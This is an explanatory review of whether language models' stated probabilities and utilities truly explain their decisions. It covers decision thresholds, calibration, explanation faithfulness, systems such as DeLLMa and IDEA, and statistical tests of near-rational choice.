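# Stated predictions and utility scores as explanations of language-model decisions

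## What it means for a stated prediction or utility to explain a decision

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that writes text one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers increasingly offer these models as assistants for decisions with uncertain outcomes, such as whether to send a patient to emergency care. Besides a recommendation, the model can give the user numbers for how likely an emergency is and how bad it would be to miss one. Asking a model for its probabilities, utilities or choices by a fixed procedure is usually called elicitation.

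These numbers are appealing because they might explain the decision. Suppose a medical assistant built on a language model fails to ask a patient an obvious follow-up question. It may have been overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may have treated bothering the patient as strongly undesirable. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who could tell which would know what to repair. But if the numbers had nothing to do with the behaviour, a developer who relied on them would repair the wrong thing.

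### Expected utility and the decision threshold

Decision theory breaks a choice into actions, states and utilities, which *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) defines for use with language models. The actions are the available options. A state is an unknown fact about the world that affects how well an action turns out. A utility is a number for how good an action is in a given state. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer chooses which fruit to plant to earn the most next year. The fruits are the actions, and next season's weather would be a state.

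Since the state is unknown, the theory averages over it. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $U(a,s)$ the utility of the action in that state. The recommended action is the one with the highest expected utility. Medical choices are often easier to put in terms of costs, which are utilities with the sign reversed, and then the lowest expected cost wins.

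Suppose a model's stated probability that a patient has a disease is 0.3. Treating a healthy patient (a false alarm) has a loss of 1, leaving a sick patient untreated (a missed case) has a loss of 4, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. Treating is wrong only if the patient is healthy, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Not treating is wrong only if the patient is sick, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The doctor should therefore treat, even though the patient is probably healthy. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

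The same arithmetic yields a general rule. Write $p$ for the probability of disease, $c_{FP}$ for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and $c_{FN}$ for the cost of a missed case (a false negative). Treating is cheaper when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting. Here the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the probability of 0.3 is above it. Doctors know this rule in a form due to Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With B = 4 and H = 1, the threshold is again 0.2.

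Djulbegovic and colleagues also describe a mistake that can occur even when the arithmetic is correct. The formula assumes that the probability and the utilities are independent. But doctors define some conditions, such as a recurrent blood clot, by the same event that treatment is meant to prevent, so that event is counted twice, once as a probability and once as a harm. Someone who sees both numbers and what they refer to might catch this mistake, which can't be detected from the word "treat" alone.

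The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so multiplying both by ten leaves it at 0.2. Elkan notes that, for making decisions, any two-by-two table of costs has a single degree of freedom. The same preference can therefore be worded in different ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats three instructions as equivalent: act when the probability is above 33%, count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet at two-to-one odds.

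A single yes-or-no choice therefore reveals very little. A model that states a probability of 0.3 and treats is acting sensibly at any cost ratio above 7 to 3. If the ratio is fixed at 4 to 1, treating is sensible at any probability above 0.2. If nobody has fixed the costs, a sympathetic reader can nearly always find some that reconcile the stated probability with the action. Wilder makes the general claim in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour.

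### Numbers that produce the action and numbers printed beside it

A stated probability can stand next to a decision for two quite different reasons.

In one arrangement, a program computes the action from the numbers. The language model supplies the 0.3, and a few lines of ordinary code compare it with 0.2 and print "treat". If the 0.3 were replaced by 0.1, the output would have to change, so the numbers explain the final step by construction. In DeLLMa, similarly, the model forecasts the states and ordinary calculation picks the action. But the numbers don't explain where the 0.3 came from, and the utilities may be partly created by the method that appears to discover them. Liu and colleagues use "elicit" to mean "construct". Their system asks the model to rank imagined outcomes in light of the user's goal and then fits a utility function to the rankings, which the farmer may or may not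 recognise as their own preferences.

In the other arrangement, the model prints the numbers and also chooses the action itself. It writes "probability 0.3, treat", which is exactly what the program would have printed. The recommendation may depend on the 0.3, or it may equally come from a tendency to recommend treatment for every patient with a fever, in which case the 0.3 doesn't affect it.

Anyone who deploys a model can use either arrangement. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency triage, describes them as alternatives. A hospital can put its cost ratio into the prompt and let the model decide, or it can keep the ratio out of the prompt and apply a fixed threshold to the model's stated probabilities.

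When the model makes the decision, a probability it states can influence that decision only if it appears earlier in the same conversation. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, information in these models flows only from earlier text to later text, so a probability written after the decision cannot have contributed to it. A probability written before the decision is part of the text from which the model generates the decision, though the model may ignore it. In the triage study, the researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither answer could affect the other. The stated probability was therefore not an input to the decision, and at most both answers reflect the same assessment of the patient.

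### Accuracy, calibration, consistency and contribution

Praise for a model's probabilities can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

A stated probability is more accurate the closer it is to the probability that the evidence supports. With a real patient, we can't observe that probability, only whether the patient turns out to be ill. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial problems in which the right answer is known from how they generated the data.

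Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. According to *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves*, if predictions are calibrated, close to x of every 100 patients with a predicted probability of x% should have the disease. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so a single prediction of 0.3 can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

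An action is consistent with the stated number if it is the best choice given that number and the costs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures inconsistency as the expected value an action loses compared with the best action under the agent's estimated belief. If we take the stated 0.3 as that belief, a model that withholds treatment from the example patient loses 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5.

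Contribution is a matter of cause and effect: did the number, or the assessment behind it, help to produce the action?

Each of the four can hold while the other three fail. Every row below uses the same costs as before, 1 and 4, so the threshold is still 0.2.

| What holds | Stated probability | This patient's actual risk | Share ill among patients given that number | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
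| Accuracy only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 in 10 | Withholds treatment, as it does from everyone |
| Calibration only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 in 10 | Withholds treatment, as it does from everyone |
| Consistency only | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3 in 10 | Treats, because the patient has a fever |
| Contribution only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | Withholds treatment, because 0.4 is below one half |

In the last two rows the patient gets the right care, since a risk of 0.3 calls for treatment and a risk of 0.1 does not. We can therefore learn little from a good outcome about whether the printed reason was any good. In the bottom row, the 0.4 affected the decision, since a 0.6 would have led to treatment, but the model applied a threshold of one half, which is the threshold for equal costs. An explanation that quoted the 0.4 together with the costs of 1 and 4 would be right about the probability but wrong about the costs.

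A model that gives every patient exactly the right probability is necessarily calibrated, but a calibrated model can still give individual patients the wrong probabilities, which can lead to worse decisions. Suppose half of a clinic's patients carry a marker that puts their risk at 0.5, and the other half have a risk of 0.1. A model that predicts 0.3 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. But a doctor who relies on that prediction will treat everyone, and the average loss for each low-risk patient will be 0.9 instead of the 0.4 it would be without treatment.

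A badly calibrated model can also be useful. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues found that the models ranked patients by risk very well. On the main set of cases, they scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. But most of the stated probabilities were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model always states half the true risk. The example patient, whose true risk is 0.3, gets 0.15, which is below the threshold of 0.2, and goes untreated. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 corrects the decision for every patient, but the stated numbers still mislead anyone who reads them as probabilities. The researchers therefore suggest choosing the threshold from a sample of locally reviewed cases, provided the relation between stated and actual risk stays stable.

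Measurements of real models also show this separation. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models act in line with the beliefs they report. Sun and colleagues summarise its finding as well-calibrated reports that do not necessarily lead to consistent actions. Their own training experiments provide stronger evidence, because they trained a model's decisions and measured the effect on its stated probabilities. When they rewarded a model only for good decisions, its decisions improved but its stated probabilities showed no corresponding improvement, so the numbers a user would read did not reflect what the model had learned about choosing.

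### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) adopt a distinction from earlier work between plausible and faithful explanations, and warn against conflating them. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the decision. For example, "The risk is 0.3 and a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, so treat" is highly plausible, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the arithmetic would still be correct if the patient's fever, rather than this calculation, had caused the model's decision, and the explanation would then be unfaithful.

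Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as what may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasons. They also argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users decide better with explanations than without does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached its answers.

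This warning applies to a language model's account of its own decision, because the model produces that account in the same way as everything else it writes. Training on text rewards likely continuations, and later training rewards answers that people prefer. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) observes that neither requires a stated probability to match how often the answer is right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) goes further, arguing that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) raise a similar doubt about reasons, asking whether models merely imitate rationales when they choose between two options.

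With people, researchers can partly solve this problem by paying for honesty. In one scheme, a person who states probability $x$ for an event receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it happens and $1-x^2$ dollars if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 0.3 expects 79 cents from saying 0.3 and 75 cents from saying 0.5, and the truthful answer always has the highest expected payment. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this does not work for a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it.

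None of this shows that the numbers are meaningless. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a mistake to infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. A program trained only to predict text might track the truth because that helps with prediction. Some people object to speaking of a model's "beliefs" at all. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) describes an audience member interrupting a talk to raise this objection. The speaker replied that it is not clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent. Smolin and Wilder avoid much of the dispute by treating a stated probability as one noisy measurement of a degree of belief, to be checked against the model's other answers. They find it a relatively good measurement, especially in the most capable models.

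That result is limited to particular models and tasks, as Jacovi and Goldberg think such results should be. They don't expect any explanation method to be faithful everywhere, and ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They hold systems advertised as transparent to the same standard. If a program chooses by comparing 0.3 with 0.2, we know that the comparison determined the decision, but experiments are still needed to show whether the 0.3 reflects the patient's symptoms or an irrelevant feature of the prompt. When the model makes the choice itself, even the comparison needs testing, for instance by editing the stated number and checking whether the decision changes.

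## Systems that compute the decision from stated forecasts and utilities

In DeLLMa, the system that advises a farmer on what to plant, an ordinary program makes the final choice. Liu and colleagues designed it this way so that a user can see why it recommends an action and which part caused a bad recommendation.

### From a farmer's question to a recommendation

The user gives DeLLMa a goal, a list of actions and some background. In the farming tests, the goal is to make the most profit from ten acres in California, and the actions are fruits to plant. The background is a summary of a US Department of Agriculture report, along with recent prices and yields.

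The system first lists unknown factors that could affect the outcome and gives each a few possible values. A choice between apples and avocados has six factors: the climate, supply-chain disruptions, and each fruit's price change and yield change. With three values per factor, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible states. A choice among seven fruits has 16 factors and about 43 million states, too many to examine one by one.

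The model then rates how likely each value is, using six phrases from "very likely" to "very unlikely". In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated continued drought "very likely", a mild improvement "somewhat likely" and a significant improvement "unlikely". The program converts the phrases to numbers using a fixed table and rescales the numbers to add up to 1. If the table gave these three phrases 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the rescaled probabilities would be 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, so the outcome rated "very likely" would be given only an even chance.

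Next, the program draws random states according to these probabilities and pairs each one with every action, so that all the fruits are compared under the same states. One pair might be planting avocados in a year of continued drought and rising avocado prices. The model ranks the pairs in batches of 32, from most to least desirable for the farmer. Consecutive batches share some pairs, which links their rankings.

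A ranking has no numbers in it, so the program has to work out utilities that would account for it. It splits each ranking of 32 into 496 comparisons between two pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of preferences:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the utilities of the two pairs, and the program looks for values that best fit all the comparisons. If the model prefers $i$ to $j$ three times out of four, the formula alone puts $u_i$ about 1.1 above $u_j$; at nine times out of ten, the gap is about 2.2. The program can also handle some contradictions between rankings by treating them as signs that two utilities are close.

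Finally, the program averages each action's utilities over the sampled states and recommends the action with the highest average. For example, suppose drought is the only factor, its probability is 0.3, and the utilities are as follows.

| | Normal year (0.7) | Drought (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocados | 10 | 1 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 |
| Pears | 7 | 6 | 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.7 |

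The program recommends avocados. If the probability of drought is $p$, avocados have an expected utility of $10 - 9p$ and pears $7 - p$. These are equal at $p = 0.375$, and above that the program recommends pears.

### What the calculation guarantees

A program performs the last step, so that step is certain to use the numbers. A farmer who accepts the utilities but thinks the probability of drought is above 0.375 therefore has a good reason to reject the advice.

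The guarantee doesn't cover the forecasts and rankings, which are ordinary outputs of the language model. DeLLMa asks the model to explain each ranking, but in the example responses the explanation comes after the ranking, so it can't have contributed to the ranking. Some of the explanations are also poor. In one, GPT-4 justified preferring avocados to grapes by citing an increase in avocado yield, then in the next sentence cited a decrease, which is what the imagined state specified.

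The fitted utilities can also be misleading. An expected utility depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, while a ranking gives only their order. The Bradley-Terry model infers the distances from how consistently the language model prefers one outcome to another, but consistency doesn't measure how much better an outcome is. For example, anyone would prefer $101 to $100 every time, even though $101 is only slightly better.

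Fitted utilities can rank the outcomes correctly and still lead to the wrong decision. The four outcomes in the table, from best to worst, are avocados in a normal year, pears in a normal year, pears in a drought and avocados in a drought. Suppose the fit gave them evenly spaced utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The recommendation would now change at a drought probability of 0.5. At 0.45, the program would recommend avocados, although pears are better under the true values.

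### Independent factors and leaking beliefs

Liu and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that the factors are independent. The program multiplies their probabilities, as if the climate had no effect on yields and yields had no effect on prices. One state it sampled combined a significant improvement in the climate with falling yields and falling prices for both apples and avocados. This could happen, but it should be less likely than the program calculates.

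The independence assumption matters because a farmer's revenue is price times yield. Suppose a fruit's price and yield are each equally likely to be 1 or 2. If they are independent, the average revenue is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. But if a poor harvest always pushes the price up, one is 2 whenever the other is 1, and the revenue is always 2. Treating them as independent overstates the fruit's value by an eighth, and might not overstate another fruit's value by the same amount.

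The other weakness is that the model's ranking of outcomes can depend on how likely it thinks they are. A utility should measure only how good an outcome would be if it happened, but the ranking prompt includes the whole background and the model's own forecast for every factor.

The explanations suggest that this happened. In a choice between apples and grapefruit, GPT-4 justified its top-ranked outcome partly by saying that continued drought was very likely and an unchanged apple yield was likely. In another case it wrote that it had considered "the most probable values of the state variables". Since these explanations come after the rankings, they are only weak evidence of what caused the rankings. A direct test would have the model rank the same outcomes with the forecast removed or altered.

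If the model's beliefs affect its utility scores, the program counts those beliefs twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warned that doctors can make a similar mistake by counting the same event as both a probability and a harm. Suppose the model scored each outcome in the crop example by its value multiplied by its probability. The recommendation would then change at a drought probability of about 0.44 instead of 0.375. At a probability of 0.4, the system would recommend the wrong fruit even though it displayed the right probability and did the arithmetic correctly.

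### The farming and stock tests

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa in 2024 on 120 farming problems and 120 stock problems, using models that are now old. The farming problems used a report from September 2021, and the right answer was the fruit whose price times yield was highest the following year. In the stock problems, the system was given 24 months of prices and had to choose the stock that would gain most between 1 and 29 December 2023.

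With GPT-4 and 64 sampled states per action, DeLLMa chose the best fruit in 73.3% of the problems and the best stock in 64.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly. Random guessing would score about 30%.

These differences are large, but they rest on less evidence than 120 independent problems would provide. Each set consists of every combination of two or more options from the same seven, so all the farming answers depend on how seven fruits did in a single year. A system that could identify only the best-performing fruit, and chose it whenever it was available, would get 63 of the 120 problems right.

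The researchers also compared the forecasts with what happened to each factor. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.062 for GPT-4, 0.064 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 0.142 for Anthropic's Claude 3. The researchers considered these errors reasonable. However, a forecaster who always gives each of three values a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated if exactly one of them comes true each time. Like the model that predicted 0.3 for every patient, such a forecaster gives the farmer no information about which outcome is more likely.

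A second measure, the negative log-likelihood, shows this more clearly because it penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what happened. Lower scores are better, and the forecaster who always says one third would score about 1.10 per factor. GPT-4 scored 1.11, Gemini 1.5 scored 1.09 and Claude 3 scored 1.20. If these are averages over factors with three values each, the models' forecasts were about as informative as equal probabilities, or slightly worse.

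To check the rankings, the researchers compared the models' preferences with human ones. Annotators saw two imagined outcomes in random order and marked which was better for the farmer or investor, or that they were unsure. GPT-4 agreed with them 70.4% of the time, Gemini 1.5 69.6% and Claude 3 65.3%. GPT-4 came fairly close to the 77.5% rate at which two annotators agreed with each other.

However, the annotators were the paper's authors, and a farmer with debts to pay might rank the outcomes differently. Agreement also can't show that the rankings are unaffected by beliefs about which outcomes are likely, because the annotators judged the outcomes with the same decision problem in view and may also have favoured likely ones.

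### How much the stated forecasts mattered

Liu and colleagues also ran an ablation, which removes or damages one part of a system to see how much it contributes. In one version, they kept the same states but gave every value of a factor the same probability. In another, they removed a factor at random, and in a third, they added irrelevant or redundant factors. They used 16 sampled states per action, so the full system was less accurate than in the main test.

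| Forecast used in the farming problems | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Equal probabilities | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| One factor removed | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Unhelpful factors added | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

GPT-4 gave two fewer correct answers out of 120 when every stated probability was discarded. A user who took the forecasts as the reason for DeLLMa's success would probably be mistaken. Most of the benefit seems to have come from making the model compare fruits under specific imagined conditions. This fits the researchers' explanation that direct questions failed because the models tended to echo the mood of the report instead of considering how things might turn out differently.

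The probabilities may have made so little difference because they contained little information to begin with, as the log-likelihoods suggest. Many choices may also have been far from the point at which the recommendation changes. And the experiment may not have removed the model's beliefs, since the model still had the agricultural report when it ranked the outcomes. If beliefs influence the utilities, they can still affect the decision after the explicit forecast is removed.

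When equal probabilities replaced Claude 3's forecasts, the system got ten fewer answers right, which suggests that the forecasts did matter. This is puzzling because those forecasts scored worse than equal probabilities would have, so replacing them should have helped, if anything. The drop could be partly chance, since the two best fruits appear together in 32 of the 120 problems and a small change in how the system compares them could change many answers at once.

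Accuracy is also the wrong measure of whether the forecasts affected the choices. GPT-4 got 72 problems right with its own forecasts and 70 with equal probabilities, but not necessarily the same ones. In principle, the two versions could have chosen different fruits on up to 98 of the 120 problems. To learn how much the forecasts mattered, we would need to know how often the recommendation changed and, when it didn't, how much the expected utilities changed.

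The program uses the forecast even when changing it doesn't change the recommendation. In the crop example, lowering the probability of drought from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves avocados ranked first, but raising it to 0.5 does not. A useful explanation would therefore include the probability at which the recommendation changes, so that the farmer can see how much the recommendation depends on the forecast.

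### Successors that return the last step to the model

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related system on the same farming and stock problems. The model lists each option's attributes, scores and weights them, and discards the less important ones. With GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, this system chose the best fruit 76.7% of the time. DeLLMa's two versions scored 27.5% and 44.2% with the same model, below the 50.8% GPT-4o scored when asked directly. DeLLMa's advantage with GPT-4 thus disappeared with GPT-4o, though the comparison doesn't show which step failed.

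DecisionFlow's own result is also sensitive to how many factors it keeps for each fruit. It scored best when it kept the three most important. Keeping only two lowered the accuracy to 52.5%, and keeping all of them lowered it to 59.2%. Chen and colleagues compared these settings on the test problems, so the best score probably overstates how well the system would do on new ones.

For an explanation, the more important difference is in the last step. DecisionFlow's equations define the choice as the option with the highest total, but its prompt leaves both the sum and the choice to the language model. In one of the errors the researchers report, the model calculated 1.26 for one strategy and 1.17 for another, then declared the second one optimal, a mistake that a program comparing the totals could not have made.

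*UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) carries the same risk. In this method, the user writes the objective as a formula. To recommend films, for instance, the model might estimate the probability that each film is a romantic comedy and the rating the user would give it, multiply the two, and return the films with the highest products. Marom reports better recommendations than with ordinary instructions for three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The formula makes the user's objective clear, but the model estimates, multiplies and chooses in one response, so its list may not follow from its estimates.

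*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) also has the model do the calculation, instructing it to work out the expected value of each option from its own probability. In one worked example, paying 50 for certain is better than a 20% chance of losing 300, because the expected loss from the gamble is 60.

*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) compared the two arrangements. In one experiment, a system had to identify a person from a partial description by asking questions, checking candidates or going back. The model estimated whether it had enough information and was on the right track, and a fixed rule used those estimates to choose the next move. In the hardest scenario, where each move affected both estimates, the system succeeded every time. When the model was given the same policy in words and chose the moves itself, it succeeded 35% of the time.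 The tests were small, designed for this comparison and run on a small model, and a stronger model might follow the written policy better.

Another of Sun's experiments shows how a separate decision rule can make errors easier to fix. A scheduling assistant had to ask for missing details before booking a meeting. With Meta's Llama 3, it failed a quarter of the time when one detail was missing. The records showed that the model had correctly identified the missing detail and the rule had correctly produced the decision to ask, but the question was about something the user had already said. Sun restricted the questions to missing details, and the assistant then succeeded every time.

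### Learning what the model's phrases mean

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) criticises DeLLMa for relying on the model for precise utilities and for assuming that factors are independent, as an earlier system called BIRD also does. IDEA drops the utilities and predicts which of two outcomes is more likely, such as whether an applicant is a good or bad credit risk.

The system gives the model up to 256 combinations of factors, such as a stable job with a poor credit history, and prompts it to rate how likely the outcome is in each case using one of seven phrases. A statistical procedure then jointly estimates the number each phrase stands for and the weight of each factor in a formula that predicts the model's ratings. When some facts about an applicant are missing, the model fills them in together so that related facts can match, such as a high income and a stable job. It does this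 50 times, and the system averages the results.

With Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, IDEA averaged 78.6% accuracy on five sets of problems, compared with 77.9% for GPT-5.2 reasoning step by step. Using a fixed table for the phrases, as DeLLMa does, lowered the accuracy to 71.8%. But the benefit depended on the model. With the smallest version of Qwen, IDEA scored 71.6%, compared with 71.4% for asking the model for a probability.

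The formula also lets people change the decision precisely. For example, a bank can ignore credit history by setting its weight to zero. When He and colleagues instead told Qwen-3-32B in words to ignore a factor, the factor lost only 6% to 41% of its influence, depending on the method. In a small study, experts who edited the weights corrected 38% of IDEA's errors, while equivalent written feedback to the model corrected 12%.

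The guarantee again covers only the formula. The language model still takes the whole application as input when it fills in missing facts. If a poor credit history leads it to fill in the applicant's job as insecure, the history can affect the result even when its weight is zero. The experiment held the other factors constant, so it could not detect this. The weights are also a simplified model of Qwen's answers, and they explain IDEA's decision but not how Qwen would have decided by itself.

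### Deciding when to ask and how much to bet

The same arithmetic can determine whether a system should ask a question before acting. In the crop example, suppose the farmer could find out for certain whether there will be a drought. They would plant avocados in a normal year and pears in a drought, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Without the information, the highest expected utility is 7.3. Knowing the answer therefore adds 1.5, and the farmer should ask only if asking lowers their utility by less than that.

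*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to assistants that book flights, shop online, play guessing games and diagnose illnesses. The model states a probability for each possible user intention and predicts the answers to a question. The utilities come from the task, so they don't have to be extracted from the model. For example, a correct diagnosis is worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. The method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, which varied the task and the penalty for asking, even though the researchers had tuned those alternatives by hand.

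The program's estimate of what an answer would be worth remains doubtful. To make this estimate, the program adds the imagined answer to the conversation and asks the model for new probabilities. Coherent probabilities must average out to the original ones over all the possible answers, but the model's may not. If every imagined answer makes the model more confident of the same thing, the program will overestimate the value of asking. *Position* (2026), a paper about systems that coordinate several models and tools, accepts that the models themselves need not reason coherently, but argues that the part of the system that chooses between them should.

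All of these systems make one decision at a time or look one question ahead. *PlanU* (2025) tested DeLLMa on puzzles that require rearranging blocks in several moves, treating each whole plan as a single decision. DeLLMa beat step-by-step reasoning on the shortest puzzles but got much worse as the number of moves grew.

Prediction markets pay out in money, so they provide clear utilities for testing forecasts and decision rules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) converts a model's stated probability into a one-dollar bet on whichever side of a question has the higher expected return at current prices. This rule is optimal if the stated probability is correct. But *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that sensible rules can lose money even when the forecast is more accurate than the market's.

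In one example from Gu and colleagues, the true probabilities of three outcomes are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. The market prices them at 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01, and a forecaster gives 0.61, 0.39 and 0. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster is closer to the truth by squared error. A rule that bets on the outcome with the largest gap between forecast and price buys the first one for 10 cents, although it is worth only 5. For this measure, Gu and colleagues instead recommend buying or selling every outcome in proportion to its gap. That rule would also sell the overpriced second outcome and make an expected profit.

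Conversely, a forecast that is worse than the market's can still lead to a profitable bet. If the true probability is 0.6, the price is 0.5 and the forecaster says 0.9, buying makes money. Profit or loss therefore doesn't show whether the forecast was good, even when a program computed the bet directly from it. On thousands of forecasts by AI models, the recommended kind of rule was the only one that reliably turned better accuracy into profit. The researchers also ran it with real money for a month on the Kalshi exchange, with encouraging early results.

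## Testing whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a decision

When a model chooses for itself, a researcher has only its stated probabilities and its choices to compare. Wilder points out that bizarre enough beliefs and preferences can rationalise anything, so this comparison seems unable to show whether the stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind the choices unless the researcher knows the model's utilities.

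One solution is to assume something about the utilities. Pal and colleagues asked models for probabilities on prediction-market questions and then had them bet. In many cases the models did not bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, which is a mistake if a model prefers winning to losing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) assumes only that utility rises with wealth. It reports that models' decisions about whether to take on paid tasks were, by contrast, approximately rational given their own stated chances of success.

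In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) record a model's stated probability that each patient has a disease, its diagnosis in a separate conversation, and whether the patient has the disease. Some patterns over hundreds of patients are impossible for any rational decision maker who believed the stated probabilities, whatever its utilities, so the test works without assuming a particular utility function.

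### A decision maker that can make mistakes

Nobody chooses the best option every time, and a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Yamin and colleagues therefore test for what they call a perturbed utility maximiser, a near-rational agent whose choices vary but respond to expected utility.

Such an agent in effect picks a probability for each action. If its belief about the states is $b$, its choice probabilities are

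$$q(b) = \arg\max_{\lambda}\left[\sum_a \lambda_a\,EU_b(a) - C(\lambda)\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is a list of probabilities, one per action, and $EU_b(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ under belief $b$. Without the penalty $C$, the agent would always take the best action. The penalty is strictly convex, which means a blend of two different lists always has a lower penalty than the average of their penalties. This can make it worthwhile for the agent to spread its choices over several actions.

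With one common penalty, $C(\lambda)=\sum_a \lambda_a \ln \lambda_a$, the probability of treating a patient is

$$q_{\text{treat}} = \frac{e^{EU(\text{treat})}}{e^{EU(\text{treat})}+e^{EU(\text{withhold})}}$$

With the earlier penalties of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed case, the agent treats half of patients whose probability of disease is 0.2, 62% of those at 0.3, and 88% of those at 0.6. The tests don't depend on this particular formula or these penalties.

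They require that utilities vary only with the action and the state, and that the penalty be the same for every patient. Two patients with the same probability of disease therefore have the same chance of treatment, even if their ages and symptoms differ.

### Sufficiency

The first test follows directly. Once we know the stated probability, the action should carry no further information about the truth:

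$$P(\text{action}\mid \text{stated probability},\ \text{truth}) = P(\text{action}\mid \text{stated probability})$$

Suppose a model gives 100 patients a stated probability of 0.3 each and then treats half of them.

| | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 treated patients | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 50 untreated patients | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| All 100 patients | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The stated probability of 0.3 is calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But a near-rational agent that believed 0.3 about each patient could only have chosen at random which half to treat, and would have treated about 15 of the 30 ill patients. This model treated 25. No choice of utilities can explain the difference, because utilities affect how many of these patients the agent treats but not which ones. The model's decisions therefore used information that its stated probability left out.

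The stated probabilities left out information that improved the model's decisions. With a loss of 1 for each false alarm and 4 for each missed case, the model's 25 false alarms and 5 missed cases give a total loss of 45. A program that applied the threshold of 0.2 to the stated probabilities would treat everyone, for a total loss of 70. A hospital that used this program instead of the model could explain its decisions more clearly, but it would make worse ones.

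A failure can have several causes. The model may have a better estimate than the one it reports, or it may report its estimate with random error, as Smolin and Wilder assume. It may also have no second estimate. For example, suppose the stated probability ignores age, older patients are ill more often, and the model treats older patients because it considers a missed case worse for them. Its actions then carry information about who is ill, but only because its utilities vary with age, which the definition doesn't allow.

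Ordinary attitudes to risk can't explain a failure of the condition. Yamin and colleagues prove that it also holds for agents that distort probabilities or weigh losses more heavily than gains, as long as their evaluation of a case depends only on their belief.

A model can also pass the test without using its stated probability to decide. If that probability takes full account of the case description, an action based only on the description adds no further information, even if the model treats everyone with a fever. A model that states random numbers and acts at random also passes.

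### Monotonicity

The second test is whether choices shift towards the actions that have higher utility in a state as the stated probability of that state rises.

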